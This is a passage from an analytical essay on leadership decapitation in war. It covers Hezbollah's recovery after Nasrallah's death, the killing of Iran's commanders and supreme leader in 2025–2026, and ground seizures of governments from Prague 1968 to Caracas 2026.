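Hezbollah's command was disrupted for only a few days, if two insiders are right. In a Reuters report reprinted as China Daily's *Hezbollah forges new command for ground war after heavy Israeli blows* (2024), they said that the group had set up a new "operations room" 72 hours after Nasrallah's death. Hezbollah's media office called one insider's account "completely false", but the group itself had just published a statement signed by an operations room. The new command relied on Hezbollah's own fixed-line telephone network, which had survived the September attacks. (In 2008 Hezbollah had fought other Lebanese factions when the government tried to ban this network.)

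On this timetable the new command was working by 30 September. Israel announced its ground invasion on 1 October, so its troops missed the period of greatest confusion.

Hezbollah's rocket fire increased after its leaders died. In August 2024 it fired about 40 rockets a day, according to Israeli Army Radio figures in Shafaq News' *More than 6 000 rockets fired from Lebanon to Israel*. Be’eri and Polak (2024), in *Hezbollah’s Attacks on Israel*, a study for the Israeli research centre Alma, counted at least 2,291 rockets and missiles in October, or about 74 a day, and four times as many attacks as in an average earlier month. In November the daily average fell to 44 rockets, according to the Institute for the Study of War (2024).

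These numbers were far below what Israel had feared. Pre-war estimates put Hezbollah's capacity at up to 1,500 missiles and rockets a day. Bombing had destroyed many of its weapons, and The Jerusalem Post reported an Israeli estimate that its firepower had fallen to 30% of its October 2023 level. But 30% of 1,500 is 450 a day, about six times the number Be'eri and Polak counted. Unless the pre-war estimate was much too high, something besides the loss of weapons was limiting Hezbollah's fire.

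Hezbollah may have fired less because its command was damaged. Before October it had accurately announced nearly all its attacks. In October it failed to claim 464 of 1,158 attacks, or 40%, and claimed another 102 that nobody could verify. Be'eri and Polak took this as a sign that headquarters was losing track of its units. Hezbollah may instead have been rationing its munitions. It said it was preparing for a long war of attrition, and Israeli officers thought it was being "economical" with its munitions. Hezbollah would have fired less whether headquarters had lost contact with its launch crews or had told them to save rockets.

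On the ground, Israel sent in four to five divisions and captured villages near the border. Israeli media reported limited resistance, but ACLED's *Q&A* (2024) recorded more than 50 armed clashes in the first four weeks and judged that Hezbollah was still trying to conduct an organised defence in some places. Hezbollah's attacks killed 40 Israeli soldiers in Lebanon and northern Israel in October. Many of its fighters were in tunnels and positions they had spent years building, so, like the Iraqi army in Kuwait, they could defend themselves with few orders. An invasion of northern Israel, for which the Radwan force had trained, would have needed far more coordination, and Hezbollah never attempted one.

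### The ceasefire of November 2024

Hezbollah took much longer to choose a new leader than it had in 1992. On 8 October Naim Qassem, Nasrallah's deputy, claimed that the group had replaced all its dead commanders. "We have no vacant posts", he said, according to ABC News' *Hezbollah leader says more Israelis will be displaced*. But the top post stayed empty until 29 October, 32 days after Nasrallah's death, when Hezbollah gave it to Qassem. He was not an obvious choice. Long War Journal had described him as an ideologue, and Chatham House had written that Safieddine was the best of the surviving officials and that the rest were not up to leading.

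For a year Hezbollah had insisted that it would stop firing only when the war in Gaza ended. Within two weeks of Nasrallah's death it hinted that it might drop this condition, according to SBS's *Hezbollah hints Gaza truce no longer a ceasefire condition*. The ceasefire of 27 November did not include the condition, and the war in Gaza continued. According to the Lebanese broadcaster Al Jadeed, Israel was to withdraw from southern Lebanon within 60 days while the Lebanese army moved into the area south of the Litani river.

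Hezbollah had made a real concession, which a defender of Warden could fairly cite. Nasrallah had publicly tied his reputation to his promise to Gaza, which a successor could abandon more easily. But Qassem had many other reasons to settle. Israel was occupying border villages and had destroyed much of the group's arsenal, and its offensive had displaced more than a million people, most of them from the Shiite community on which Hezbollah depends. All of this happened in the same two months, so the effect of the killings alone cannot be measured.

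Whatever persuaded Qassem, Hezbollah's leaders could still accept terms and get thousands of fighters to comply. Israel therefore won this concession through coercion rather than strategic paralysis.

The fall of the Syrian dictator Bashar al-Assad on 8 December further weakened Hezbollah by cutting the main land route for weapons from Iran. Assad fell after the ceasefire, so his fall cannot explain Hezbollah's decision to sign it. Israel's campaign may have contributed to his fall, however, because Hezbollah's fighters had helped to keep him in power and could no longer do so.

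### Rebuilding in small cells

Hezbollah largely held its fire for the next fifteen months. Israel kept troops at five points in southern Lebanon and continued to bomb, killing roughly 500 people. In November 2025 it killed Haytham Ali Tabatabaei, a survivor of the 2024 campaign who had become Hezbollah's chief of staff. Hezbollah was also under pressure from a new Lebanese government, which had taken office promising to disarm it and in August 2025 told the army to draw up a plan.

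Meanwhile, Iran supplied replacements. About 100 Revolutionary Guards officers arrived soon after the ceasefire and filled some of the gaps themselves, according to two people quoted in Arab News' *How Iran’s IRGC rebooted Lebanon’s Hezbollah to be ready for war* (2026), another Reuters report. They retrained fighters and replaced the hierarchy, which Israeli intelligence had penetrated, with small units that knew little about each other's operations. Warden's rings describe an enemy that can draw only on its own people, but Hezbollah could borrow experienced commanders from an ally.

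The new structure was partly a return to an old one. Since 2006, and especially while fighting for Assad in Syria, Hezbollah had come to resemble a conventional army with long chains of command. Hezbollah sources told Middle East Eye that the survivors went back to semi-autonomous units, which follow guidance prepared for different scenarios and do not wait for constant direction. The success of Israel's decapitation campaign pushed Hezbollah back to this form of pre-delegated authority.

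On 2 March 2026, two days after the United States and Israel went to war with Iran and killed its supreme leader, Hezbollah opened fire on Israel again. On 11 March it launched more than 200 missiles in a coordinated attack with Iran, according to Axios' *Israel planning massive ground invasion of Lebanon, officials say* (2026). A senior Israeli official said Israel had been ready for a ceasefire in Lebanon until that attack. Seventeen months after losing almost its entire military leadership, Hezbollah could still coordinate a large strike with an ally more than a thousand kilometres away.

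Hezbollah was still weaker than in 2023. The Times of Israel's *Hezbollah rationing munitions as it braces for full-scale Israeli invasion* described fighters in small groups who avoided communication devices and had to save ammunition. Isolated units are harder to betray but also harder to assemble for a big operation. Dispersal similarly protected German aircraft factories but reduced their output.

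Israel resumed killing Hezbollah commanders. By about 20 March it claimed to have killed two officers equivalent to major-generals, four to brigadier-generals and eight to colonels, along with 22 battalion-level commanders, according to The Jerusalem Post (2026). In April, the day before a ceasefire, it killed the commander of the Bint Jbeil sector near the border. The Israeli military said he was the fourth holder of that post it had killed in recent years, The Times of Israel reported. Hezbollah could evidently keep filling the post even though Israel kept finding the commanders it appointed.

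### Still armed at the end of 2026

The second war was about as deadly for Lebanon as the first. The health ministry counted 4,390 deaths between 2 March and 5 November 2026, out of 8,957 since October 2023, according to Shafaq News' *Israel ties withdrawal to Hezbollah, Hamas disarmament* (2026). In June Lebanon and Israel agreed a framework under which Israel would gradually withdraw and the Lebanese army would replace it. Later that month Ben Kimon (2026), in *Hezbollah regroups as Israel holds fire under Lebanon ceasefire*, reported that Hezbollah was regrouping and gathering intelligence. In November Israel's defence minister said his troops would stay until Hezbollah had disarmed.

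Qassem refuses to disarm, and Hezbollah now defends the November 2024 agreement, which it accepted when it was at its weakest. On 25 November he rejected the June framework as illegal and said that Hezbollah still recognised the 2024 agreement, according to *Sheikh Qassem* (2026) from Al-Ahed News, an outlet close to the group.

The Lebanese government has gone further against Hezbollah than any before it. It banned the group's military activities in March, and on 1 December it referred 13 people accused of smuggling explosives for Hezbollah to a national security court. Hezbollah's supporters responded by protesting for four days and blocking roads in Beirut, and five soldiers were wounded. Qassem then promised a campaign of sit-ins and demonstrations but said he did not want a civil war, according to Arab News' *Hezbollah chief vows more protests against Lebanese government*.

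Magid reported on 3 December that talks between the Israeli and Lebanese armies would resume the following week after stalling for months (*Israeli, Lebanese military officials to meet next week amid extended lull*, 2026). Israel complains that Lebanon is doing too little to disarm Hezbollah, and the Lebanese government replies that Israel's continuing attacks make this harder.

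## The killing of Iran's commanders in 2025 and its supreme leader in 2026

Iran could lend Hezbollah experienced officers after 2024, but Iran had no ally to do the same for it. Israel killed most of Iran's top commanders in June 2025, and in February 2026 Israel and the United States killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. The supreme leader is a cleric who serves for life, commands the armed forces and outranks the elected president. He also controls the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a force separate from the regular army that operates most of Iran's missiles. Khamenei was killed from the air, so his death can show what such a killing does to a state, which the strikes on Saddam could not because the bombs missed him.

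### The commanders of June 2025

Israel attacked Iran before dawn on 13 June 2025. Within hours it had killed the heads of the general staff, the Revolutionary Guards, the Guards' missile force and the wartime joint headquarters. Two days later it killed the Guards' intelligence chief.

| Post | Killed in June 2025 | Successor | What happened to the successor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chief of the general staff | Mohammad Bagheri | Abdolrahim Mousavi, same day | Killed 28 February 2026 |
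| Commander of the Revolutionary Guards | Hossein Salami | Mohammad Pakpour, same day | Killed 28 February 2026 |
| Head of the wartime joint headquarters | Gholam Ali Rashid | Ali Shadmani, same day | Fatally hit on 17 June 2025 |
| Commander of the Guards' missile and drone force | Amir Ali Hajizadeh | Majid Mousavi, next day | Still in post when the 2026 war began |
| Head of the Guards' intelligence | Mohammad Kazemi | Majid Khademi, within days | Killed 6 April 2026 |

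Iran could fill the posts this quickly because Khamenei, who made the appointments, was still alive. According to unnamed American officials, President Donald Trump had vetoed an Israeli plan to kill Khamenei on 15 June.

Iran sent about 100 drones towards Israel on the first morning, and air defences stopped nearly all of them. It fired its first ballistic missiles that evening, some eighteen hours after the Israeli attack began. Over the twelve-day war, Iran fired roughly 550 ballistic missiles and around 1,000 drones. The largest salvoes came in the first two days. A week later, Iran was often firing a few dozen missiles a day or fewer.

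Israel was attacking missile launchers at the same time as commanders, but the two kinds of loss should affect missile fire differently. On any day,

missiles fired = min(missiles ordered, working launchers × launches per launcher).

Killing commanders lowers the first term until Iran replaces them, and destroying launchers lowers the second until Iran builds or repairs more. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Iran has 400 launchers and each can fire once every four days, so it can fire at most 100 missiles a day. If Israel destroys half the launchers, the limit falls to 50, and replacing dead generals quickly does not raise it.

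The delay on the first day fits the loss of commanders, especially as Hajizadeh had died with much of his staff in an underground headquarters. But Israeli aircraft were also bombing missile bases, so some crews may have had orders and no safe way to bring their missiles out. The later decline fits the loss of launchers better than the loss of commanders, because the successors were in post by then. Israel claimed to have destroyed or disabled about half of the launchers, and its aircraft were searching western Iran for the rest. Iran may also have been saving missiles for a longer war.

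On this reading, the killings gained Israel most of a day at best. That time was still useful, because Israel used it to attack air defences and missile sites before Iran could respond in strength. Iran was still able to fight for the remaining eleven days, and to stop when the two sides agreed a ceasefire on 24 June.

### The morning of 28 February 2026

Eight months later the attackers tried to kill all the state's top leaders at once. At about 9:30 a.m. Tehran time, Israeli jets hit Khamenei's compound with about thirty precision munitions. The CIA had tracked his movements for months, and the attackers had timed the strike for a meeting of senior officials. The strike killed Khamenei, a daughter, a granddaughter, a son-in-law and a daughter-in-law.

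Israel also struck a meeting of the Defence Council, killing the council's secretary, Ali Shamkhani, and the defence minister, Aziz Nasirzadeh. The attack also killed Pakpour and Abdolrahim Mousavi, who had taken over the Guards and the general staff in June. Mohammad Shirazi was also killed that day. He had headed Khamenei's military office since 1989 and handled business between the supreme leader and the commanders. American and Israeli cyber operations had reportedly disrupted Iran's command and sensor networks before the aircraft arrived.

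The attackers hit the ruler, his senior officers and the links between them in a single morning, just as Warden had recommended. Israel had needed about two weeks to do something similar to Hezbollah. The attackers also struck before Iran could disperse its leaders.

For the rest of that day, nobody in Iran publicly admitted that Khamenei was dead. The foreign ministry spokesman called him "safe and sound", and two news agencies claimed he was commanding the war. The Supreme National Security Council, which coordinates defence and foreign policy, confirmed his death early on 1 March.

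Iran's forces began firing at the United Arab Emirates before this was settled, at about 12:53 p.m. local time, less than three hours after the strike on the compound. In 2025, after an attack that spared the supreme leader, Iran took about eighteen hours to fire its first ballistic missiles. It had more warning in 2026, since talks with the United States had broken down and its officials had spent weeks preparing for war. Even so, the faster response is strong evidence against the idea that killing the leaders would leave the missile crews with nobody to direct them.

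Iran then fired at Israel, American bases and several Arab states. The United Arab Emirates' count of the weapons it shot down roughly indicates the pace of the attacks.

| Shot down over the Emirates | 28 February to 9 April | 10 April to 10 May |
|---|---|---|
| Ballistic missiles | 537 (about 13 a day) | 14 |
| Cruise missiles | 26 | 3 |
| Drones | 2,256 (about 55 a day) | 9 |

Iran fired more weapons than these figures show, because they leave out weapons that got through and those aimed at targets outside the Emirates. The numbers fall between the two columns because of a ceasefire on 8 April. In Israel, Iranian attacks killed 26 people, including nine in one neighbourhood of Beit Shemesh on 1 March.

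### Choosing a new supreme leader

Iran had abolished the post of deputy supreme leader in 1989. When a supreme leader dies, Article 111 of its constitution gives his duties to a council of three until the Assembly of Experts, a body of 88 elected clerics, chooses a replacement. The council took over on the morning of 1 March. Its members were President Masoud Pezeshkian, Chief Justice Gholam-Hossein Mohseni-Ejei and Alireza Arafi, a cleric from the Guardian Council, which vets laws and candidates.

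Electing a permanent leader was harder. The Assembly tried five or six times to meet in person and gave up each time for fear of an air strike. It met online on 3 March. The exile broadcaster Iran International reported that the chairmen gave opponents of the leading candidate, Khamenei's son Mojtaba, little time to speak and then called a vote. Bombs hit the Assembly's office in Qom after members had voted but before officials had finished counting.

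Mojtaba reportedly won that vote, but Ali Larijani stopped the announcement. Larijani was secretary of the Supreme National Security Council, and many newspapers called him the most powerful man in the country. The New York Times reported that he thought Mojtaba would divide Iran and argued that the constitution required members to vote in person. He also warned that Mojtaba would be in danger if named. Opponents then produced the dead leader's will, which asked that no member of his family succeed him.

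Commanders of the Guards kept pressing members to choose Mojtaba. Eight members said they would boycott a second session in protest. The Assembly voted on 8 March and announced early the next morning that it had elected Mojtaba unanimously. The New York Times put his support at 59 of the 88 members, just enough for the two-thirds he needed. Iran International estimated that he had received roughly 50 votes.

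The process was irregular, and some members did not know about the last meeting. But eight days after the supreme leader's death, it produced a successor whom the president, the chief justice and the Guards all accepted. Hezbollah, which was not a state and had fewer people to consult, had taken 32 days to replace Nasrallah.

The bombing may have helped Mojtaba's side. It prevented the open meeting that his opponents wanted and gave his supporters a reason to hurry. It also made the clerics more dependent on the Guards, who could protect or threaten them. Bombing an election is unlikely to help the more cautious candidate. Trump said before the result that the attack had killed most of the people Washington had in mind as successors: "Second or third place is dead."

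Israel continued to kill senior officials. Its defence minister had already said that any new supreme leader would be a target. On the night of 16–17 March an air strike killed Larijani, who had been moving between hiding places and had survived earlier attempts to kill him. Another strike the same night killed Gholamreza Soleimani, commander of the Basij, the militia that the regime uses against protesters. On 6 April Israel killed Khademi, the Guards' intelligence chief. About fifty senior officials died in all.

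Larijani's death removed the main opponent of Mojtaba's appointment, whom many analysts also regarded as a pragmatist able to negotiate. In September John Sawers, a former head of Britain's foreign intelligence service, told the Financial Times he believed Israel had killed Larijani because he might have reached a deal. Sawers was inferring a motive, and Israel had another obvious one, since Larijani was running the war. But if Larijani could have ended the war on terms acceptable to both sides, the attackers lost that chance by killing him, whatever their reason.

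### Mosaic defence

Iranian officers call their way of surviving such attacks "mosaic defence". Mohammad Ali Jafari, a Guards commander, developed it in the years after the American invasion of Iraq. He and his colleagues had watched Saddam's centralised army wait for orders that came late or made no sense. From 2008 the Guards reorganised into provincial commands, each with its own weapons and supplies. If a command loses contact with Tehran, its commander is already authorised to keep fighting under general instructions. If he dies, a named successor takes over.

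Jafari had an invasion in mind. He expected each province to go on resisting as a separate piece after foreign troops had cut the country up. The same arrangement also makes an attack on the national leadership less useful. Suppose, for illustration, that an attacker has a 90% chance of silencing any one headquarters. If every unit depends on a single headquarters, the attacker silences all of them with probability 0.9. If each of Iran's 31 provinces has a command able to act alone, and the attacks succeed or fail independently, the probability of silencing all of them is

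0.9³¹ ≈ 0.04,

and on average about three commands are left to fight. The real chances are not independent, because an intelligence service that has penetrated one command may have penetrated others. A few surviving provinces also cannot do everything that a whole state can.

Delegation also makes it harder to stop a war. If each of the 31 commands independently had a 98% chance of receiving and obeying a ceasefire order, the probability that all of them would do so would be 0.98³¹, or about 53%. There would be a 47% chance that at least one command broke the truce.

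Abbas Araghchi, Iran's foreign minister, described this problem early in the war, saying that military units were isolated and acting on general instructions given in advance. Such units cannot easily combine their missiles in one large salvo, and they cannot change targets in response to news. They may also attack countries that the government would prefer to leave alone. In the first week of March, Pezeshkian apologised to Iran's neighbours for the attacks on them. The apology angered senior Guards commanders, who reportedly pushed for the final vote on Mojtaba in response.

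Araghchi's remark should be treated with some caution, because a minister whose country is bombing its neighbours has good reason to blame units he cannot reach. The quarrel over the apology suggests that some powerful officers wanted the attacks to continue. Tehran had also not lost control for good. Figures from the Emirates show that fire there fell from dozens of weapons a day to less than one after the ceasefire, so most units evidently got the order and followed it. It is unknown whether someone in Tehran ordered the 26 missiles and drones that the Emirates shot down in the following month, or whether local commanders fired them on their own authority.

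Iran may have come close to strategic paralysis for a few days in early March, when its units were following old instructions and its government was apologising for the results. Because those instructions were to keep shooting, any paralysis gave the attackers little relief.

### A forecast that held

The National Intelligence Council, which brings together the judgements of the American intelligence agencies, had concluded before the war that even a large campaign was unlikely to change Iran's regime. This forecast is more useful than most explanations of why the regime survived, because the analysts made it before they knew the result. But one correct forecast is only modest evidence of insight, and an analyst who knew nothing about Iran could have made the same one, because governments seldom fall to bombing alone. Iraq's, for example, survived it in 1991.

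Others had expected Khamenei's death to matter more. John Bolton, a former American national security adviser, had argued that the regime would be vulnerable when he died. On the day of the strike, Reza Pahlavi, the exiled son of Iran's last shah, declared the end of the Islamic Republic, though he soon said Iranians would still have to overthrow it themselves.

Many Iranians celebrated in the streets, and in the town of Dehloran a crowd cheered as a statue of Khamenei came down. Thousands of others mourned him. Security forces opened fire on some of the celebrations. Only weeks before, they had put down a much larger wave of protests with great loss of life, so the people most likely to revolt had just seen what would happen if they did. When Benjamin Netanyahu, Israel's prime minister, announced Larijani's death, he said he hoped it would give Iranians a chance to remove their rulers. This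 was political decapitation in Pape's terms. Killing the head of the Basij served the same aim, but no revolt followed.

Predicting that someone would succeed Khamenei was easier than predicting who. In 2023 Israeli military intelligence thought the successor could be Ebrahim Raisi, then president, but he died in a helicopter crash the next year. In 2025 Khamenei himself reportedly named three clerics in case he was assassinated, and Mojtaba, who did succeed him, was not among them. An attacker who kills a ruler to get a better one must therefore rely on the kind of judgement about people that intelligence services most often get wrong.

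### Martyrdom and its critics

Pape argues that killing the leader of a nationalist movement or state makes him a martyr and hardens his successors. A successor who owes his position to a martyr would look like a traitor if he accepted the killers' terms, and his rivals would quickly say so.

Mojtaba Khamenei fits this description unusually well. The first day's strikes killed his father, his wife and a sister, and the government later confirmed that air strikes had injured him too. In his first message, a written statement on 12 March, he promised revenge. The New York Times reported that anger at Trump and Netanyahu had helped turn the Assembly against the moderates' candidates, including former president Hassan Rouhani. Mojtaba's father reportedly did not want him as successor, and his claim would have been weaker without the killing.

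There are other explanations for Iran's hard line. Mojtaba had been a leading candidate for years, and the Guards, who have their own reasons to oppose concessions, put him in office partly by intimidation. They might have done the same if the elder Khamenei, who was 86, had died naturally. Iran's leaders also appear to think they are winning, which would give them reason to hold firm even if he had not been killed. Swan, Schmitt and Bergman, in *Iran targets ships, downs US drones as Strait of Hormuz fighting escalates*, describe Israeli intelligence assessments that many Iranian leaders believe American public opinion would not let Trump sustain another long campaign.

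Defenders of the strikes reply that the campaign left Iran much weaker and shouldn't be judged by whether it toppled the regime. They argue that the regime survived because no armed opposition was ready to take advantage. White House spokeswoman Anna Kelly told Swan and colleagues that the campaign had destroyed Iran's missiles, missile factories and navy, which Iran had meant to use as a shield for a nuclear programme.

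Iran lost a great deal, but Kelly's account is too generous. Hindustan Times' *Trump considering another round of mass strikes on Iran as tensions escalate* reported that by the middle of November Trump was considering new intelligence that Iran was rebuilding its missile and drone arsenals and advancing its chemical and biological weapons programmes. Moreover, the losses Kelly lists came from bombing ships, factories and launchers. They are evidence for attacking an enemy's weapons, and the United States and Israel could have destroyed all these targets without killing Khamenei.

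The point about armed opposition is stronger. NATO's aircraft had helped to bring down Gaddafi because Libyan rebels could march into Tripoli, and nobody was in a position to march into Tehran. But this was already true on 27 February, before the strikes. If decapitation needs an army on the ground to succeed, planners should include one in the plan and treat its absence as a reason to expect failure.

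### The war in late 2026

The April ceasefire did not end the war. In July the United States reimposed a naval blockade of Iranian ports and began escorting merchant ships through the Strait of Hormuz, the narrow exit from the Persian Gulf. Iran responded to American strikes at the start of September with missiles and drones, and Trump promised more strikes, according to Arab News' *US military completes latest strikes against Iran* (2026). In late October the United States decided to respond more forcefully to Iranian attacks.

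By early December the fighting over the strait was the most intense since the summer. American officials told Swan and colleagues that Iran had hit at least 15 commercial ships under US protection in the second half of November, and that US forces were intercepting about a dozen drones a day. On 21 November an Iranian drone destroyed the radar of a US air defence battery in Bahrain. US aircraft were bombing missile sites along the coast almost every other day, but the officials said this had not slowed the attacks on shipping. The United States had lost 69 large drones since February, including about a quarter of its Reaper fleet.

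Iran seems to be choosing its targets with some care. Its officials privately admit that they cannot sink American warships and do not want to restart an all-out war, so they attack merchant ships to put pressure on the blockade. Nine months after its supreme leader and most senior generals were killed, Iran can adjust how it uses force to serve a political purpose.

Iran and the United States describe the Strait of Hormuz very differently. CBS News' *Iran claims more tankers hitting sea mines in Strait of Hormuz* reported Iran's claim on 3 December that another oil tanker had caught fire after hitting a mine. The American command for the region said that the shipping lanes were clear of mines and that more than 4,000 merchant ships had passed under its protection in recent months. The Times of Israel's *US destroys Iranian sea drone attempting to lay mines* (2026) reported that the command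 had also destroyed a sea drone that was trying to lay mines that day. Both accounts may be exaggerated, but most ships are evidently getting through, although Iran is making the passage dangerous.

Officials in Washington are discussing whether to kill more Iranian leaders. NBC News reported on 24 November that the idea, long among Trump's options, had come up again in recent weeks. Supporters want to remove hardliners and increase pressure on the remaining leaders, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump administration debates strikes on senior Iranian leaders*. Hürriyet Daily News' *US mulls high-profile assassinations in Iran* adds that they believe new killings would show Tehran that Washington can eliminate its leaders at will. Opponents fear that the strikes would harden Iran's position, damage American credibility in later talks and expose American officials to revenge.

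The supporters are proposing coercion, since they want to frighten the surviving leaders into settling. They have to explain why more killings would succeed when about fifty did not. They could argue that the earlier killings came quickly at the start of a war, when Iran's leaders had no time to bargain, and that a slower threat against named men might work better. The opponents can point to Mojtaba, who has not given way even though he knows Israel has threatened to kill whoever holds his office.

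Trump's closest advisers already read daily intelligence reports about Iranian plots to kill senior members of the administration, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and others have moved into military housing.

A settlement would need Mojtaba's consent, and he is hard to reach. He did not appear in public in the weeks after his election and missed the main memorial service for his father in April. He sets strict guidelines for Iran's negotiators and must approve any concession. The mediating countries complain that they cannot talk to him directly, and say that negotiations often seem to make progress until he rejects the compromise. Hiding protects him from air strikes, but it also slows any settlement that the threat of strikes might produce.

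Netanyahu has pressed Trump for a joint bombing campaign of four to seven days, and Trump has heard that Israel may attack alone. But Netanyahu is only a caretaker because his coalition lost its majority in October's election, and Trump has said that Israel should wait until it has a stable government. Trump's own party lost control of Congress in November, partly because of the war. On 3 December he contrasted Iran with Venezuela, where American forces had seized Nicolás Maduro in January, and claimed that he could end the Iran war "very quickly". He had not decided whether to resume major strikes. In November interviews he suggested that he might wait until the new year, and said he had the money to continue until the end of January.

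## Governments seized on the ground: Prague, Kabul, Panama and Caracas

Trump's comparison of Iran with Venezuela leaves out that aircraft killed Iran's supreme leader from a distance, whereas American soldiers entered the Venezuelan capital and took the president away alive. The Venezuelan operation was a coup de main, a sudden ground assault that seizes a government or capital. Unlike the airmen who hunted Saddam, soldiers on the ground can see whom they have caught, search the next room if their target is not there, and install a new ruler the same night.

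Four of the five assaults below succeeded, at least as military operations. Russia's attempt on Kyiv failed.

| | Attacking force | Time taken | What happened to the leader | Who ruled next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prague, August 1968 | About 250,000 troops, later perhaps 500,000 | About ten hours to arrest Dubček | Back in office within a week, out by April 1969 | Dubček, then Gustáv Husák |
| Kabul, December 1979 | About 660 men at the palace, thousands more in the city | Under an hour for the palace, a night for the city | Killed | Babrak Karmal |
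| Panama, December 1989 | About 27,000 troops | About a day to break the army, two weeks to catch Noriega | Surrendered, then prison in the United States | Guillermo Endara |
| Caracas, January 2026 | More than 200 soldiers and 150 aircraft | About two and a half hours | Flown to New York for trial | Delcy Rodríguez |
| Kyiv, February 2022 | A few hundred paratroopers, then tens of thousands of troops by road | Abandoned after five weeks | Stayed in office | Volodymyr Zelensky |

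### Prague, 1968

Alexander Dubček, the leader of Czechoslovakia's Communist Party, had relaxed censorship and promised a more democratic socialism. Soviet leaders feared losing control of the country, and late on 20 August 1968 they invaded it with help from Poland, Hungary and Bulgaria. Soviet agents seized Prague's airport, and transport planes full of paratroopers began to land. The Czechoslovak army's leaders had ordered it not to fight. The next morning Soviet soldiers and Czechoslovak secret policemen arrested Dubček in his office, and the Soviets soon flew him and his closest colleagues out of the country.

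The political half of the plan went wrong at once. It relied on hardliners in the party's ruling Presidium, some of whom had secretly written to the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, to ask for help. They planned to outvote Dubček that night, invite the troops in and form a government led by one of them, Alois Indra. But news of the invasion arrived before they could force a vote, and the Presidium condemned it by seven votes to four. President Ludvík Svoboda then refused to appoint Indra's government, so the invaders had nobody to replace the leaders they were holding.

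The invaders also failed to silence the radio. An official who sided with them ordered the national transmitters off during the night, but technicians switched them back on. After Soviet troops stormed the radio building, broadcasters carried on from factories and army transmitters, passing the programme from one hidden station to the next. They read out the number plates of secret police cars, told people to take down street signs, and summoned the delegates to a party congress. On 22 August more than a thousand delegates slipped into a Prague factory and elected a leadership without the hardliners.

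The Soviet leaders therefore had to negotiate with their prisoners. They brought Dubček to Moscow, where Svoboda had flown to demand his release, and talked for several days. On 26 August all but one of the Czechoslovaks signed a protocol that accepted Soviet troops, restored censorship and annulled the factory congress. Dubček then returned home as party leader.

Unarmed resistance in Prague won only a delay of about eight months, although people often cite it as proof that such resistance can defeat a coup de main. The radio and the congress had shown that the country could manage without its captured leaders, yet most people still treated those leaders' signatures as binding. Once Dubček had signed the protocol, he had to enforce it himself, and he steadily lost support. His successor, Husák, had been a deputy prime minister in the reform government. Soviet troops stayed until 1991.

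### Kabul, 1979

Hafizullah Amin, who seized power in Afghanistan in September 1979, faced a widespread revolt against communist rule and repeatedly asked for Soviet troops. Soviet leaders thought he was losing the war and suspected him of turning towards the Americans, but Amin trusted the Soviets. Soviet advisers worked throughout his army, and a battalion of Soviet soldiers from Central Asia, dressed in Afghan uniforms, helped guard his palace. When more Soviet troops began to land at Kabul on 25 December, he believed they had come to help him.

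Two days later an agent in the palace kitchen poisoned Amin's lunch, but Soviet doctors who knew nothing of the plot revived him. That evening an explosion cut Kabul's telephone lines and the assault began. Advisers had already persuaded some Afghan units to hand in ammunition or remove their vehicles' batteries. By one count the palace had about 2,200 defenders, more than three for every attacker, but the Soviets took it and killed him. Other units captured about twenty more sites, including military headquarters, communications centres and prisons.

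A Soviet transmitter then broadcast a recorded speech by Babrak Karmal, an exiled communist from a faction that Amin had persecuted. Unlike Indra in Prague, Karmal was ready to take over before the first shot, but few Afghans accepted him. The Afghan army lost more than half its men, mostly through desertion, while the guerrillas received weapons and money from the United States, Saudi Arabia and Pakistan. Soviet leaders replaced Karmal in 1986 and withdrew their army in 1989, after losing about 15,000 soldiers. Estimates of the Afghan dead range from several hundred thousand to well over a million.

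Much of the country had already rebelled before the raid, so the raid did not cause this war. But it left the Soviet army responsible for winning the war on behalf of a ruler everyone knew the Soviets had installed.

### Panama, 1989

In May 1989 Manuel Noriega, the general who controlled Panama, annulled a presidential election that the opposition candidate, Guillermo Endara, had apparently won. American prosecutors had indicted Noriega for drug trafficking. When the United States invaded on 20 December, about half of the invasion force was already in the country, at bases beside the Panama Canal. Some troops were within a few kilometres of their targets.

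The planners could also learn from a failed coup that October, when some of Noriega's own officers captured him but loyal units rescued him within hours. In December American troops attacked or blocked those same units at the outset. They struck about two dozen sites during the first night. Only a few thousand members of the Panama Defence Forces had trained for combat, and the Americans broke the force as an organised army within about a day.

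Noriega escaped capture and hid in the city for four days, then took refuge in the Vatican's embassy and surrendered on 3 January 1990. His freedom made little difference because he no longer had an army to command. In the western provinces, about 2,000 men surrendered after American officers telephoned their garrison commanders and threatened to attack. A Warden-style attack on the telephone network would have made those calls impossible.

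Endara had taken the oath at an American base shortly before the invasion began. His votes gave him a claim to office that Karmal never had, and armed resistance faded within days. But the Defence Forces had also been the police, so when they collapsed, crowds looted Panama City until American soldiers restored order. The fighting killed 23 American servicemen and, by the American military's estimate, about 500 Panamanians, a figure others consider too low. Endara's government had to build a new police force largely from Noriega's men, and in December 1990 American troops helped it put down a revolt led by a former police chief.

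### Caracas, January 2026

American forces captured Nicolás Maduro exactly 36 years after Noriega's surrender, in a much smaller operation. General Dan Caine, the most senior American officer, described the preparations at a press conference reported in Defense One's *How 'Absolute Resolve' harnessed 150 aircraft and more* (2026). For months, intelligence teams had studied where Maduro lived and travelled, what he ate and what pets he kept. They were building a "pattern of life", a record of a person's habits, movements and contacts used to predict where they will be. The force was ready by early December and waited for the right weather.

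Trump gave the order at 10:46 p.m. Washington time on 2 January. Aircraft took off from about twenty bases and ships, and helicopters flew the assault force towards the coast about thirty metres above the water. Other aircraft bombed Venezuela's air defences, and most of Caracas lost its electricity, which Trump attributed to "a certain expertise that we have". In Warden's terms this was a parallel attack, but it was meant to open a corridor for the helicopters.

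The helicopters reached Maduro's compound at 2:01 a.m. local time and came under fire, which damaged one. *Imagery from Venezuela Shows a Surgical Strike, Not Shock and Awe*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, puts the force in the city at more than 200 special operations troops. They took three minutes to find Maduro and his wife, according to New York Times sources cited in the Washington Examiner's *US forces killed ‘large part’ of Maduro’s security team during capture*. Trump said Maduro had reached the steel door of a safe room but could not close it in time. By 4:29 a.m. the helicopters were back over the sea with both prisoners.

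Cuba reported that 32 of its soldiers died, and Venezuela reported 23 of its own, according to Dawn's *23 Venezuelan, 32 Cuban troops were killed during US raid* (2026). American officials put the total death toll, including civilians, at 75 or more, according to The Week's *How many died in the US strike in Venezuela?* (2026). No Americans died. The Cubans had served as Maduro's bodyguards, which suggests he trusted foreigners more than his own army.

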